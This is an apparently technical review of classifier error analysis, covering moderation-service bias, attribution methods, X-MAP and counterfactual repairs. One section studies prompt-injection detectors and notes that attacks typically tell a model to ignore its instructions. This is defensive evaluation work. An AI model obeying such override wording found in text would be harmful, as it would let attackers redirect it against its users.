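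Since 8 September 2026, Google has let registered political candidates, parties and committees become verified senders, whose messages reach personal Gmail inboxes if the senders follow the rules. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that they must pass identity checks and keep the share of emails that users mark as spam below 0.3 per cent over 14 days. Anyone repeating the link test now also has to keep the sender's verification status constant.

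### An audit of five moderation services

Commercial moderation services are easier to study than Gmail because they accept a piece of text and return a score. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services in 2024. They first measured error rates on four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate speech, while SBIC and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and threats. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

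| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
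| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The figure of 33.2 per cent for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the texts were hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3 per cent implies that the service missed about 54 per cent of them.

Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, yet it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 83 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

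### Swapping identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues suspected that the services relied on words for social groups. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each naming a marginalised group and the corresponding dominant group. They swapped the terms in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain, and compared the scores.

Most terms for marginalised groups raised the hate score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, which raised the score in every service. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. Terms for Asian and Latino people had little effect or lowered the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, these results are direct evidence that the terms themselves can push harmless text towards a false positive.

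The swaps generally had less effect in hateful sentences, probably because other words had already brought the score close to its maximum. An auditor who tested only hateful sentences would underestimate the bias.

A high error rate for texts about a group doesn't prove that the group's name is the cause. Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims, but swapping in terms for Muslims changed its scores less than Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suspect that the errors were caused by related words such as "Islam", which their list of swaps did not cover.

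### Word attributions from a service's scores

A swap test examines only the words that someone thought to include. To look for other words that affect the score, Hartmann and colleagues computed SHAP values for the texts in HateXplain and ToxiGen that each service had misclassified. They split the texts into BERT's tokens, replaced tokens with BERT's mask token, and calculated each token's attribution from the changes in the service's score. They grouped similar tokens, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged the attributions in each group.

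This took more than a million queries, even though it covered only the errors. Perspective allowed one query per second and OpenAI allowed 25. At those rates, LIME's default of 5,000 copies per message would take 83 minutes on Perspective and just over three minutes on OpenAI's service. Microsoft charged 40 cents per 1,000 calls, so the same 5,000 copies would cost 2 dollars. The SHAP analysis of Perspective and Microsoft's service required two weeks of continuous requests. Swap tests need only two queries per pair, so an auditor with a small budget should start with them.

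Identity terms were prominent in the false positives of every service. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the five groups of tokens with the highest attributions were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. In hateful texts that the services missed, words with positive associations such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often pushed the score down.

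The attributions have weaknesses that an outsider can't fully remove. Most providers didn't disclose their model type, so some services may have treated the mask token as a strange word instead of missing text. BERT's tokens also don't necessarily match a service's own. Microsoft's list for missed hate speech included the fragments "ple" and "unce", which a reader can't interpret. And because the analysis covered only errors, it can't show whether the same terms influenced correct decisions just as much.

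### Coding the errors by hand

Hartmann and colleagues also read a random 5 per cent of the errors, drawn proportionally from the two datasets. The sample contained 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Two of the researchers assigned each text to a type of failure known from earlier research, such as misclassifying a reply to hate speech as hate speech.

The researchers coded the first 10 per cent together and another 10 per cent independently, then settled their disagreements. In a third round of 10 per cent, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives. These values exclude texts that either coder had marked as unsure. They then divided the remaining 70 per cent equally between themselves.

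Neutral sentences that a service flagged because of an identity term made up 15 to 27 per cent of the false positives for four services, but only 6 per cent for Perspective. The coders were unsure about 9 to 17 per cent of the false positives and judged another 2 to 13 per cent to be hate speech, so some of them may be labelling errors in the datasets.

The coders used the SHAP highlights to decide why a service had failed, so these percentages don't independently confirm the SHAP results. If the highlights were wrong, some of the codes were too. The swap tests are better evidence that identity terms are a cause of the failures, since they don't depend on SHAP.

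### When the service changes or closes

The error rates describe the services in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues ran the accuracy and swap tests in March and April and again in June and July, with consistent results, but they warn that any later change to a service could alter the results. Most providers disclosed little about their models or versions, so customers may not notice a change unless they regularly send the same test messages and compare the scores.

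Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will keep it active only until 31 December 2026 and will not help customers move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who may need to explain one of Perspective's past decisions should run the swap tests and save the scores before then.

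## Finding the patterns behind a classifier's errors

A filter's owner, unlike an outsider, can collect every known error, explain each one and look for shared causes. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) separates systematic errors, which have a common cause, from random ones, such as novel misspellings, which don't. If fifty missed messages all contain a word the filter doesn't know, one change may fix them all. Unrelated errors would each need a special case, and adding special cases tends to create new errors elsewhere.

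### From a count of errors to groups

The owner should start by counting false positives and false negatives separately, as shares of the messages where each could occur. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa to find toxic comments in Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested it on 4,000 of them:

| Comments | Passed | Flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
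| Non-toxic | 3,566 | 118 | 3% |
| Toxic | 120 | 196 | 38% |

Only 316 of the comments were toxic, and the model missed more than a third of them. Dhara and Sheth nevertheless conclude that it leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards missing toxic comments, because it made similar numbers of the two kinds of error, 118 and 120. The model's accuracy was 94 per cent, but a classifier that never flagged anything would have reached 92.

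The next step is to check the labels, because attributions can't explain an error when the label itself is doubtful. Dhara and Sheth's labels, for example, come from cutting a continuous toxicity score at 0.5, so a comment with 0.49 counts as non-toxic and one with 0.50 as toxic. For each large group of errors, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of labelling with language models, recommends reading five cases, or up to ten if the source of the errors remains unclear. The reviewer first asks whether the written labelling rules determine the correct label.

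The rest of the procedure is:

1. Set aside the errors that a different threshold would fix at an acceptable cost.
2. Compute attributions for the remaining false positives and false negatives, using a method that has passed a planted-shortcut test on a similar model.
3. Group errors with similar top features, for example with the clustering that Ebert and colleagues used.
4. Compare each group with correctly classified messages.
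5. Read several messages from each group to see what they have in common besides the highlighted words.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but without it an analyst can mistake the filter's normal behaviour for a cause of errors. Suppose a filter has flagged 1,900 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and has correctly passed 7,900 legitimate ones. The table gives the share of messages in which each word is among the five strongest pushes towards spam:

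| Word | False positives | Correctly flagged spam | Correctly passed mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| urgent | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| invoice | 40% | 5% | 2% |

Examining only the errors doesn't show which of the three words matters most. "Please" is equally common in false positives, real spam and passed mail, so it doesn't set the errors apart. "Urgent" is no more common in false positives than in real spam, but it is much more common in them than in passed mail. The filter flagged 40 of the 198 legitimate messages (20 per cent) that "urgent" pushed strongly towards a spam verdict, compared with about 1 per cent of all legitimate mail. "Invoice" is more common in false positives than in either of the other groups. It is also easier to fix, because only 95 correct detections rely on it, compared with 760 for "urgent".

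Analysts can also group errors by source, length or subject, without using attributions. Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on specialised texts in *PIDS-Bench*. Among harmless texts, logistic regression flagged 25 per cent of legal texts, 0.4 per cent of code and no medical texts. Grouping errors takes much less computation than SHAP, and analysts can use the groups to choose which messages to explain first.

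### X-MAP

Zhang and colleagues automate the comparison with correct decisions. Their method, X-MAP, works on groups of features, called topics, instead of single words:

1. It splits each message's SHAP values by sign. A feature with a value of +2 counts as 2 points of support for spam and none for "legitimate", and a feature with −2 counts the other way round.
2. It selects 200 features for each class with the square-root ranking rule. The quotas work out at 130 words, 60 phrases and 10 structural features.
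3. It puts the support values in a table with one row per message and one column per feature, and approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. One of the smaller tables links messages to ten topics and the other links topics to features, so features that tend to push the same messages end up in the same topic.
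4. It assigns each feature to its strongest topic, adds up a message's support by topic, and divides by the total. The result is a list of shares that sum to 1.
5. It averages the support over all correctly flagged spam to get a spam profile, and over all correctly passed mail to get a legitimate profile.
6. It measures how far each message is from the profile of the class that the classifier chose.

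As printed, the ranking rule in step 2 raises the scores of rare features, although Zhang and colleagues added a minimum of 0.05 to keep such features from dominating. The formula uses either the share of messages in which a feature is active or 0.05, whichever is larger. A feature active in 0.1 per cent of messages therefore gets about seven times the score it would have without the minimum.

The distance in step 6 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a message with topic shares p and a profile with shares q, it is:

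JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the message and the profile have no topic in common. An invented example with three topics shows how it behaves:

| | Prizes | Accounts | Payments | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam profile | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Prize scam | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Genuine invoice, flagged as spam | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

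The invoice is far from the profile because nearly all of its support for spam comes from payment words. The divergence depends only on the shares of support, so a message with weak evidence gets the same divergence as one with strong evidence if the mix is the same.

For logistic regression on text messages, the average divergences were:

| Messages | Profile | Average divergence | Standard deviation |
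|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged spam | spam | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| False positives | spam | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Correctly passed messages | legitimate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False negatives | legitimate | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The gap is more than two standard deviations for false positives but only a little over one for false negatives. For the support vector machine, false negatives were less than twice as far away as correctly passed messages (an average of 0.19 against 0.11), although Zhang and colleagues' abstract states that errors lie at least twice as far away as correct decisions.

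### X-MAP against uncertainty scores

A simpler way to find likely errors is to use the classifier's own probability, assuming that a decision made at 0.55 is more likely to be wrong than one made at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues compared X-MAP with several such uncertainty scores, which all gave the same results on this two-class task. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision.

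X-MAP beat the uncertainty scores only on messages that logistic regression had flagged as spam, where it reached 0.976. On messages flagged by the support vector machine, it reached 0.957 against 0.973 for the uncertainty scores, and on those flagged by naive Bayes, 0.948 against 0.982. On messages passed as legitimate, it reached 0.881 against 0.937 with logistic regression as the classifier, 0.803 against 0.903 with the support vector machine, and 0.728 against 0.864 with naive Bayes.

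These are also the best results from eight versions of X-MAP on the same test messages. The 0.976 comes from a version that replaces the topic shares with a measure of how evenly the support is spread over similar topics. To catch 95 per cent of the false positives, this version would also have to reject 9 per cent of the correctly flagged spam. The plain version described above has an AUROC of 0.941 and would have to reject 40 per cent. On messages that the support vector machine passed, the version that scored 0.976 scored 0.572, little better than guessing.

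There is therefore a stronger case for using X-MAP to explain errors than to detect them, since a probability of 0.55 doesn't show what went wrong. But Zhang and colleagues report distances and detection rates without describing any of the ten topics, so we don't know whether an analyst would find the topics meaningful. X-MAP also compares false positives only with correctly flagged spam, so it can identify messages flagged for unusual reasons. It would miss a genuine bank alert flagged for the same urgent wording as a real scam, because the alert would lie close to the spam profile.

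### X-MAP as a second check

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. An uncertainty score first rejected the most doubtful decisions, with its cut-off set to catch 95 per cent of the classifier's errors. X-MAP then restored the rejected decisions that fitted the profile of their class. The results below are for the plain version, with totals calculated from the reported rates:

| Classifier | Correct decisions restored | Errors let back in | Errors still caught |
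|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 903 of 957 (94%) | 78 of 506 (15%) | 428 |
| Support vector machine | 2,631 of 3,055 (86%) | 100 of 188 (53%) | 88 |
| Naive Bayes | 3,038 of 3,204 (95%) | 214 of 281 (76%) | 67 |

Zhang and colleagues subtract the errors from the restored decisions and report the difference as a net gain (2,824 for naive Bayes). This treats a scam that gets through as no worse than a correct decision that someone has to review. With naive Bayes, the second check undid about three quarters of the first one's work. Loosening the cut-off for the uncertainty score would also restore correct decisions and let some errors back in, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how the two methods compare.

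### Invented messages and missing labels

The data behind these results is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to add messages until the classes were balanced, but they don't say how many they added or how they checked them. They then used half of the data for testing. Half of the original SMS collection would be 2,787 messages, but the uncertainty score rejected about 3,485 messages for naive Bayes. If that figure is for text messages, as the discussion of the results suggests, the test half must have included generated messages.

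About 13 per cent of the original collection is spam. If it was balanced by adding spam, that would have taken roughly 4,000 generated messages, more than five for every real spam message. The spam profile would then mostly describe how a language model writes spam.

Zhang and colleagues also removed stopwords, which are very common words that carry little meaning alone. Standard lists include "your", the word that ranked first in Sajad's phishing example, so X-MAP could not have found that word if it used one of these lists. The phishing data also has the familiar problem of mixed sources, because it combines a mailing-list collection with a set of Nigerian fraud emails.

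Building the profiles requires labels to show which decisions were correct. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they used the training half or the test half. If they used the test half, each correctly classified message helped to form the profile it was later compared with, which would make the results look slightly too good. A team can still build the profiles from any labelled sample, then score a new message using only its SHAP values and the classifier's decision.

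### Why missed messages often have nothing to highlight

X-MAP's weaker results on false negatives fit a more general difference between the two kinds of error. If the toy filter flags a message at a threshold of 50 per cent, the message scores at least 2 points more than an empty one. Its Shapley values add up to that difference, so at least one word must have pushed the score up, and an analyst can find it.

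A false negative can occur without a cause of this kind. A scam about an unpaid parcel fee contains none of the toy filter's three words, so it scores −2, the same as an empty message, and every word gets an attribution of zero. Attribution can't highlight the cause of this error, because the cause is something the filter never learned.

Some false negatives do have a visible cause. If the threshold is 95 per cent, a scam containing "free", "prize" and "meeting" gets through because its spam probability is only 0.88. Without "meeting", the probability would be 0.98. The word's attribution of −2 shows that it lowered the score.

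Changing the baseline can help with the other cases. If the baseline is a message that contains "free" and "prize", the parcel scam gets −3 for each of those missing words. These scores confirm that the scam lacks the filter's usual cues, but they don't identify which words in the scam the filter should have learned.

Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and integrated gradients to their toxicity classifier and found the same contrast. In false positives, the attribution was concentrated on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton. In false negatives, where the toxicity was indirect or depended on context, the attributions were weak and spread over many words.

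These findings come from hand-picked examples, and Dhara and Sheth don't report how many of the 118 false positives and 120 false negatives fit the description. Harmless comments that the classifier correctly passed would probably also have weak, scattered attributions, so an analyst couldn't use such attributions to spot a missed toxic comment. Integrated gradients also tend to spread credit more widely than SHAP, so part of the pattern may come from the method.

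Phishing filters show a similar split. Sajad reports that false positives were typically urgent but genuine alerts, while the missed emails were polished messages that avoided the usual trigger words. But false negatives can have a visible cause. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a version of the language model Gemma trained to detect spam and phishing passed professionally formatted newsletters that were labelled as spam, and the SHAP values showed which tokens had pushed them towards "legitimate". An owner should therefore separate false negatives with strong negative attributions, which may share a misleading cue, from those with almost none, which probably need new training examples.

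Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked GPT-4o whether harmless comments from three collections were toxic. Roughly half of its false positives contained no offensive term, so a list of such terms would have missed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo even flagged the comment "Yes you are." Comments without offensive terms were far more numerous, though, so an offensive term still made a false positive much more likely.

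To look for other causes, Wang and colleagues prompted three language models to describe who might have written each comment and in what situation. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories were more prominent in the imagined scenes for false positives than in those for correctly passed comments. This method can suggest causes that aren't apparent from a comment's words, but the researchers don't treat the scenes as faithful explanations. Putting comments into a political context raised the false positive rate by less than one percentage point compared with a neutral context.

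### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Some false positives from prompt-injection detectors have a clear cause. Many attacks tell a language model to ignore its instructions, so a detector can learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack, much as commercial moderation services react to identity terms. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) shows the second version of ProtectAI's widely used detector flagging a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

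Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this problem. They chose the trigger words by comparing how often words occur in attacks and in harmless prompts, without using attributions:

1. They ranked all words by frequency in each collection and subtracted the rank in attacks from the rank in harmless prompts. If "ignore" were the 40th most common word in attacks and the 3,000th in harmless prompts, its difference would be 2,960.
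2. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words from the top of this list. Three people with security expertise then rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and Li and Liu kept the words with an average above 3.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked them by hand.

The list doesn't depend on any particular detector, so the same test works for all of them, including commercial ones. But word frequencies describe the data, not what a detector has learned, so a detector may ignore some of the listed words and react to unlisted ones.

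Li and Liu checked their own detector, InjecGuard, more directly by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noting which ones it classified as attacks. This finds tokens that trigger the detector on their own, but it misses combinations. For example, the toy filter flags "free" and "prize" together but would flag neither word alone.

In Li and Liu's tests, ProtectAI's detector flagged 24 per cent of the harmless prompts with one trigger word, 52 per cent of those with two and 54 per cent of those with three. Newer results come from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, who tested eight safety models, including their own LLaDA-Guard:

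| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models in the table are general safety filters, so their much lower rates don't show that injection detectors have improved. These filters look for harmful requests, and the word "ignore" is not a sign of one. NotInject also contains no attacks, so a model that never flags anything gets a perfect score. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 harmless prompts but caught only 28 per cent of the attacks.

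Some of the increase in false positives from one trigger word to three may come from technical subject matter, because the subjects of the prompts change along with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions increase from 16 to 41. The counts are also small. Granite Guardian's rates correspond to 2, 6 and 12 prompts, and a model that flags none of 113 prompts could still have a true rate of up to 2.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

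A detector that does well on NotInject may do badly on other harmless prompts with the same words, but the evidence for this in *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) may come from an evaluation with swapped labels. *CAPTURE* placed the trigger words in ordinary requests to assistants for subjects such as travel and shopping. It reports that InjecGuard, which flagged about 13 per cent of NotInject, flagged at least 98 per cent of these requests in five of six subject areas and missed at least 98 per cent of the attacks in the same five. A detector that gets nearly everything wrong is separating the two classes almost perfectly, which is why the labels may have been swapped. The results for another detector, Fmops, also suggest a swap, because it flagged nothing in *CAPTURE*'s tests but about 94 per cent of the NotInject prompts in Li and Liu's.

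Shire and Kim provide firmer evidence that the problem extends beyond NotInject. They trained a DeBERTa detector that reached an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts. They also tested it on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all about security, instructions or how language models behave, and it flagged 31 per cent. No threshold reduced this rate to 10 per cent while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above, so the choice of threshold does not fully explain the errors.

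A simple set of keyword rules had similar trouble. It caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks in the ordinary test data, but it flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless prompts about such subjects, which use the same vocabulary as attacks.

Knowing the trigger word is still not enough to understand a group of errors. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search of one month of GitHub discussions for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. Of the 123 matches that remained after filtering, 116 were false positives. The matched phrase was the whole reason for each decision, but the researchers still had to read the false positives to find out why they were wrong. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injections. Dropping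 ambiguous phrases from the list might fix the 53, but it wouldn't help with the quoted attacks, which can have the same wording as real ones.

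## Confirming the cause of an error pattern and repairing it

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 100 legitimate messages, and in 40 of them "invoice" is among the words that push the score most strongly towards spam. The filter may be reacting to the word itself, to any request for payment, or to something else common in invoices, such as a reference number. A high attribution for "invoice" fits all three explanations, because attribution methods divide credit among words that occur together, and because deleting the word also removes part of the message's meaning. A correlation in the training data doesn't confirm the cause either, because the filter may not have learned it. The error groups that X-MAP or clustering produces are therefore hypotheses about causes.

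Counterfactual edits can test suspected causes of an error pattern. Changing "Your invoice for March is attached" to "Your bill for March is attached" removes the word "invoice" but keeps the meaning and the correct label. If the spam score falls reliably across many such edits, the filter is reacting to the word. If it doesn't, the cause is probably the request for payment or another part of the message. Swap tests on live filters use the same logic, but a filter's owner can also see the exact score and retrain the model.

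### From candidate rules to confirmed cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues as well as the test. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Earlier research had found that classifiers often take negation as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. The method has six steps:

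1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The method removes duplicates and repairs or discards faulty rules, which cut 625 candidates to 172.
3. For each rule and label, a program calculates the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. If half of the pairs containing "never" are contradictions, compared with a quarter of the others, the odds ratio is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. The program keeps associations that are significant in two separate parts of the data and selects ten rules.
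4. It looks at texts where a rule is true but the associated label is wrong. A rule stays in the test only if the classifier chooses that label more often there than when the rule is false.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the rule becomes false and the correct label stays the same. The code checks the first condition. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the other by labelling the new text without seeing the intended answer.
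6. The program measures how far the edit moves the classifier:

shift = probability of the associated label for the edited text − its probability for the original

A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1 per cent level. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs of each. Four of the ten show the range of results:

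| Cue | Odds ratio | Pairs of texts | Average shift for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half of the shorter one's words | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 points | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | neither |

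Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. For BERT, the result is better described as inconclusive, because the shift is about as large as for some confirmed cues but there were only 27 pairs. By their estimate, a test of that size had a 34 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The third row supports their point better. On the same 78 pairs, BERT's probability fell clearly and RoBERTa's hardly moved, although both models were trained on the same data.

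Errors in the edits make the smaller shifts less reliable. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. On the inference data, 45 of 50 had. If one edit in ten changes the label, and the classifier correctly lowers its probability by 80 points for those edits, the average falls by 8 points even if the classifier uses no shortcut. The real distortion was probably smaller, since the doubtful edits were mostly mild, such as changing "never" to "rarely". The method also compares each edited text only with its original, so some of the fall may come from the rewriting itself. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

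### What a confirmed cue means

The same procedure confirmed none of the sentiment rules it tested. Of the 20 rules selected by the statistics from two sets of film reviews, such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", 13 had enough examples to test. Removing the words moved BERT's probability by less than one point on average. BERT may still use these words, because the edits had to preserve the review's opinion and so left or added other signs of praise, which BERT evidently also recognised, as a sentiment classifier should.

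On Civil Comments, all ten cues passed for both models. Seven concerned religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or related social issues. The largest shift, 67 points for BERT, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". But insults are evidence of toxicity. A counterfactual test can establish that a classifier depends on particular wording, but a person still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

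### Starting from attributions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used an earlier method that starts from the classifier's own attributions. They ranked words in film reviews by how much attention BERT gave them, then repeated the ranking on restaurant reviews with the same model. "Great" should matter in both, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films, so they flagged words that ranked much higher in one collection as possibly spurious. Some flagged words would be valid evidence for only one subject, such as "delicious" for food. To filter these out, they replaced each flagged word with synonyms and kept the words for which accuracy changed most.

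Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table gives the share of words that they considered shortcuts:

| Reviews | After ranking by attention | After comparing collections | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

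Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar final shares, 34 per cent for films and 60 per cent for restaurants. These figures measure whether people see a word as irrelevant. Only the synonym step tests whether BERT depends on the word, and it doesn't check the new sentence. When one replacement changed "bread I made fresh" to "loaf I made fresh", BERT's prediction went from negative to positive, but the odd phrasing may have contributed.

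The two approaches miss different things. Wang and colleagues' method can find a word that nobody would have thought of, such as a brand of saucepan, but it needs a second collection in which the cue is absent or useless. If two spam collections both took their legitimate mail from Enron, "enron" would rank highly in both and the method would miss it. Highlighted words also can't express a cue such as length, which UNMASK's rules can. One of the cues UNMASK confirmed was a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first. But it searches only for cues that a language model proposes and can write as code, which excludes most cues of topic and style.

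### Deleting words and penalising attributions

The simplest repair is to remove the cue from the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this repair in 2016 on their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words from message headers. Its accuracy was 94 per cent on test posts but 57.3 per cent on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism. After they removed many of the irrelevant features by hand, a new version scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone who compared the two versions only on the test posts would have chosen the original, even though it was less accurate on the web pages.

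Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could make such repairs too. In each of three rounds, a worker looked at ten LIME explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. This took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier, removed about 200 words and clearly improved accuracy on the web pages. But deletion doesn't always fix the underlying problem. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters instead.

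Deleting a word also discards whatever real evidence it carried. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, instead kept the words and added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × the sum, over listed words, of (attribution − target)²

The target attribution for identity terms was zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer, gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. On template sentences, the sum of the differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Accuracy on ordinary comments rose from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent, whereas replacing every identity term with one shared token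 lowered it to 93.9. Liu and Avci acknowledge that someone must supply the list of identity terms and that the network will fail to detect an identity term used as an insult.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a similar penalty to BERT. Their attribution for a word is the fall in score when padding replaces it, averaged over different surrounding words that a language model supplies. They tested the result on news articles that mention the groups and are presumably harmless. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment:

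| Training method | Articles passed, original study | F1 on hate speech, original study | Articles passed, repeat | F1 on hate speech, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 77.8% | 67.9 | 70.5% | 60.1 |
| Identity terms deleted | 89.8% | 63.4 | 84.4% | 57.8 |
| Weak penalty | 83.2% | 69.5 | 74.6% | 64.2 |
| Strong penalty | 90.1% | 66.7 | not repeated | not repeated |

Both studies found that the weak penalty improved both measures, and that deletion let through more articles but worsened detection. The gain on the articles is uncertain because the standard deviations between training runs were about 5 points. On data from a white supremacist forum, the original study reported that the share of articles passed rose from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent with the strong penalty, but Purohit and colleagues found a slight fall.

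Newer versions need no list of words. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, penalise the quarter of tokens with the highest attributions in each text. This treats real evidence of sentiment, such as "terrible", in the same way as a shortcut. When they trained RoBERTa on three kinds of reviews and tested it on tweets, F1 fell by 0.244 with this method and by 0.261 when they chose the tokens at random, a difference about as large as the spread between training runs.

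*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a classifier to match target attributions, taken partly from a larger language model. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy at sorting bank enquiries into 77 types from 92.6 to 93.5 per cent on ordinary test questions and from 70.3 to 85.0 per cent on questions with misleading keywords. The second gain may be overstated, because one of the methods that supplied the target attributions also selected the misleading keywords.

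### Retraining on balanced groups

Another repair changes which examples the classifier learns from. For the "invoice" cue, the owner would divide the training mail into four groups: spam with the word, spam without it, legitimate mail with it and legitimate mail without it. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, "invoice" no longer predicts the class. The smallest group limits the size of the sample. If only 100 legitimate messages contain the word, the balanced sample has 400 messages, which may be too few to retrain a whole transformer. The owner could instead retrain only its last layer.

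Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed rules to form such groups. On Civil Comments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups and reported the worst of the 16 results. Retraining BERT's last layer raised this worst result from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. RoBERTa's worst result rose from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent for BERT with groups labelled by hand, so automatic rules can apparently replace hand labelling here.

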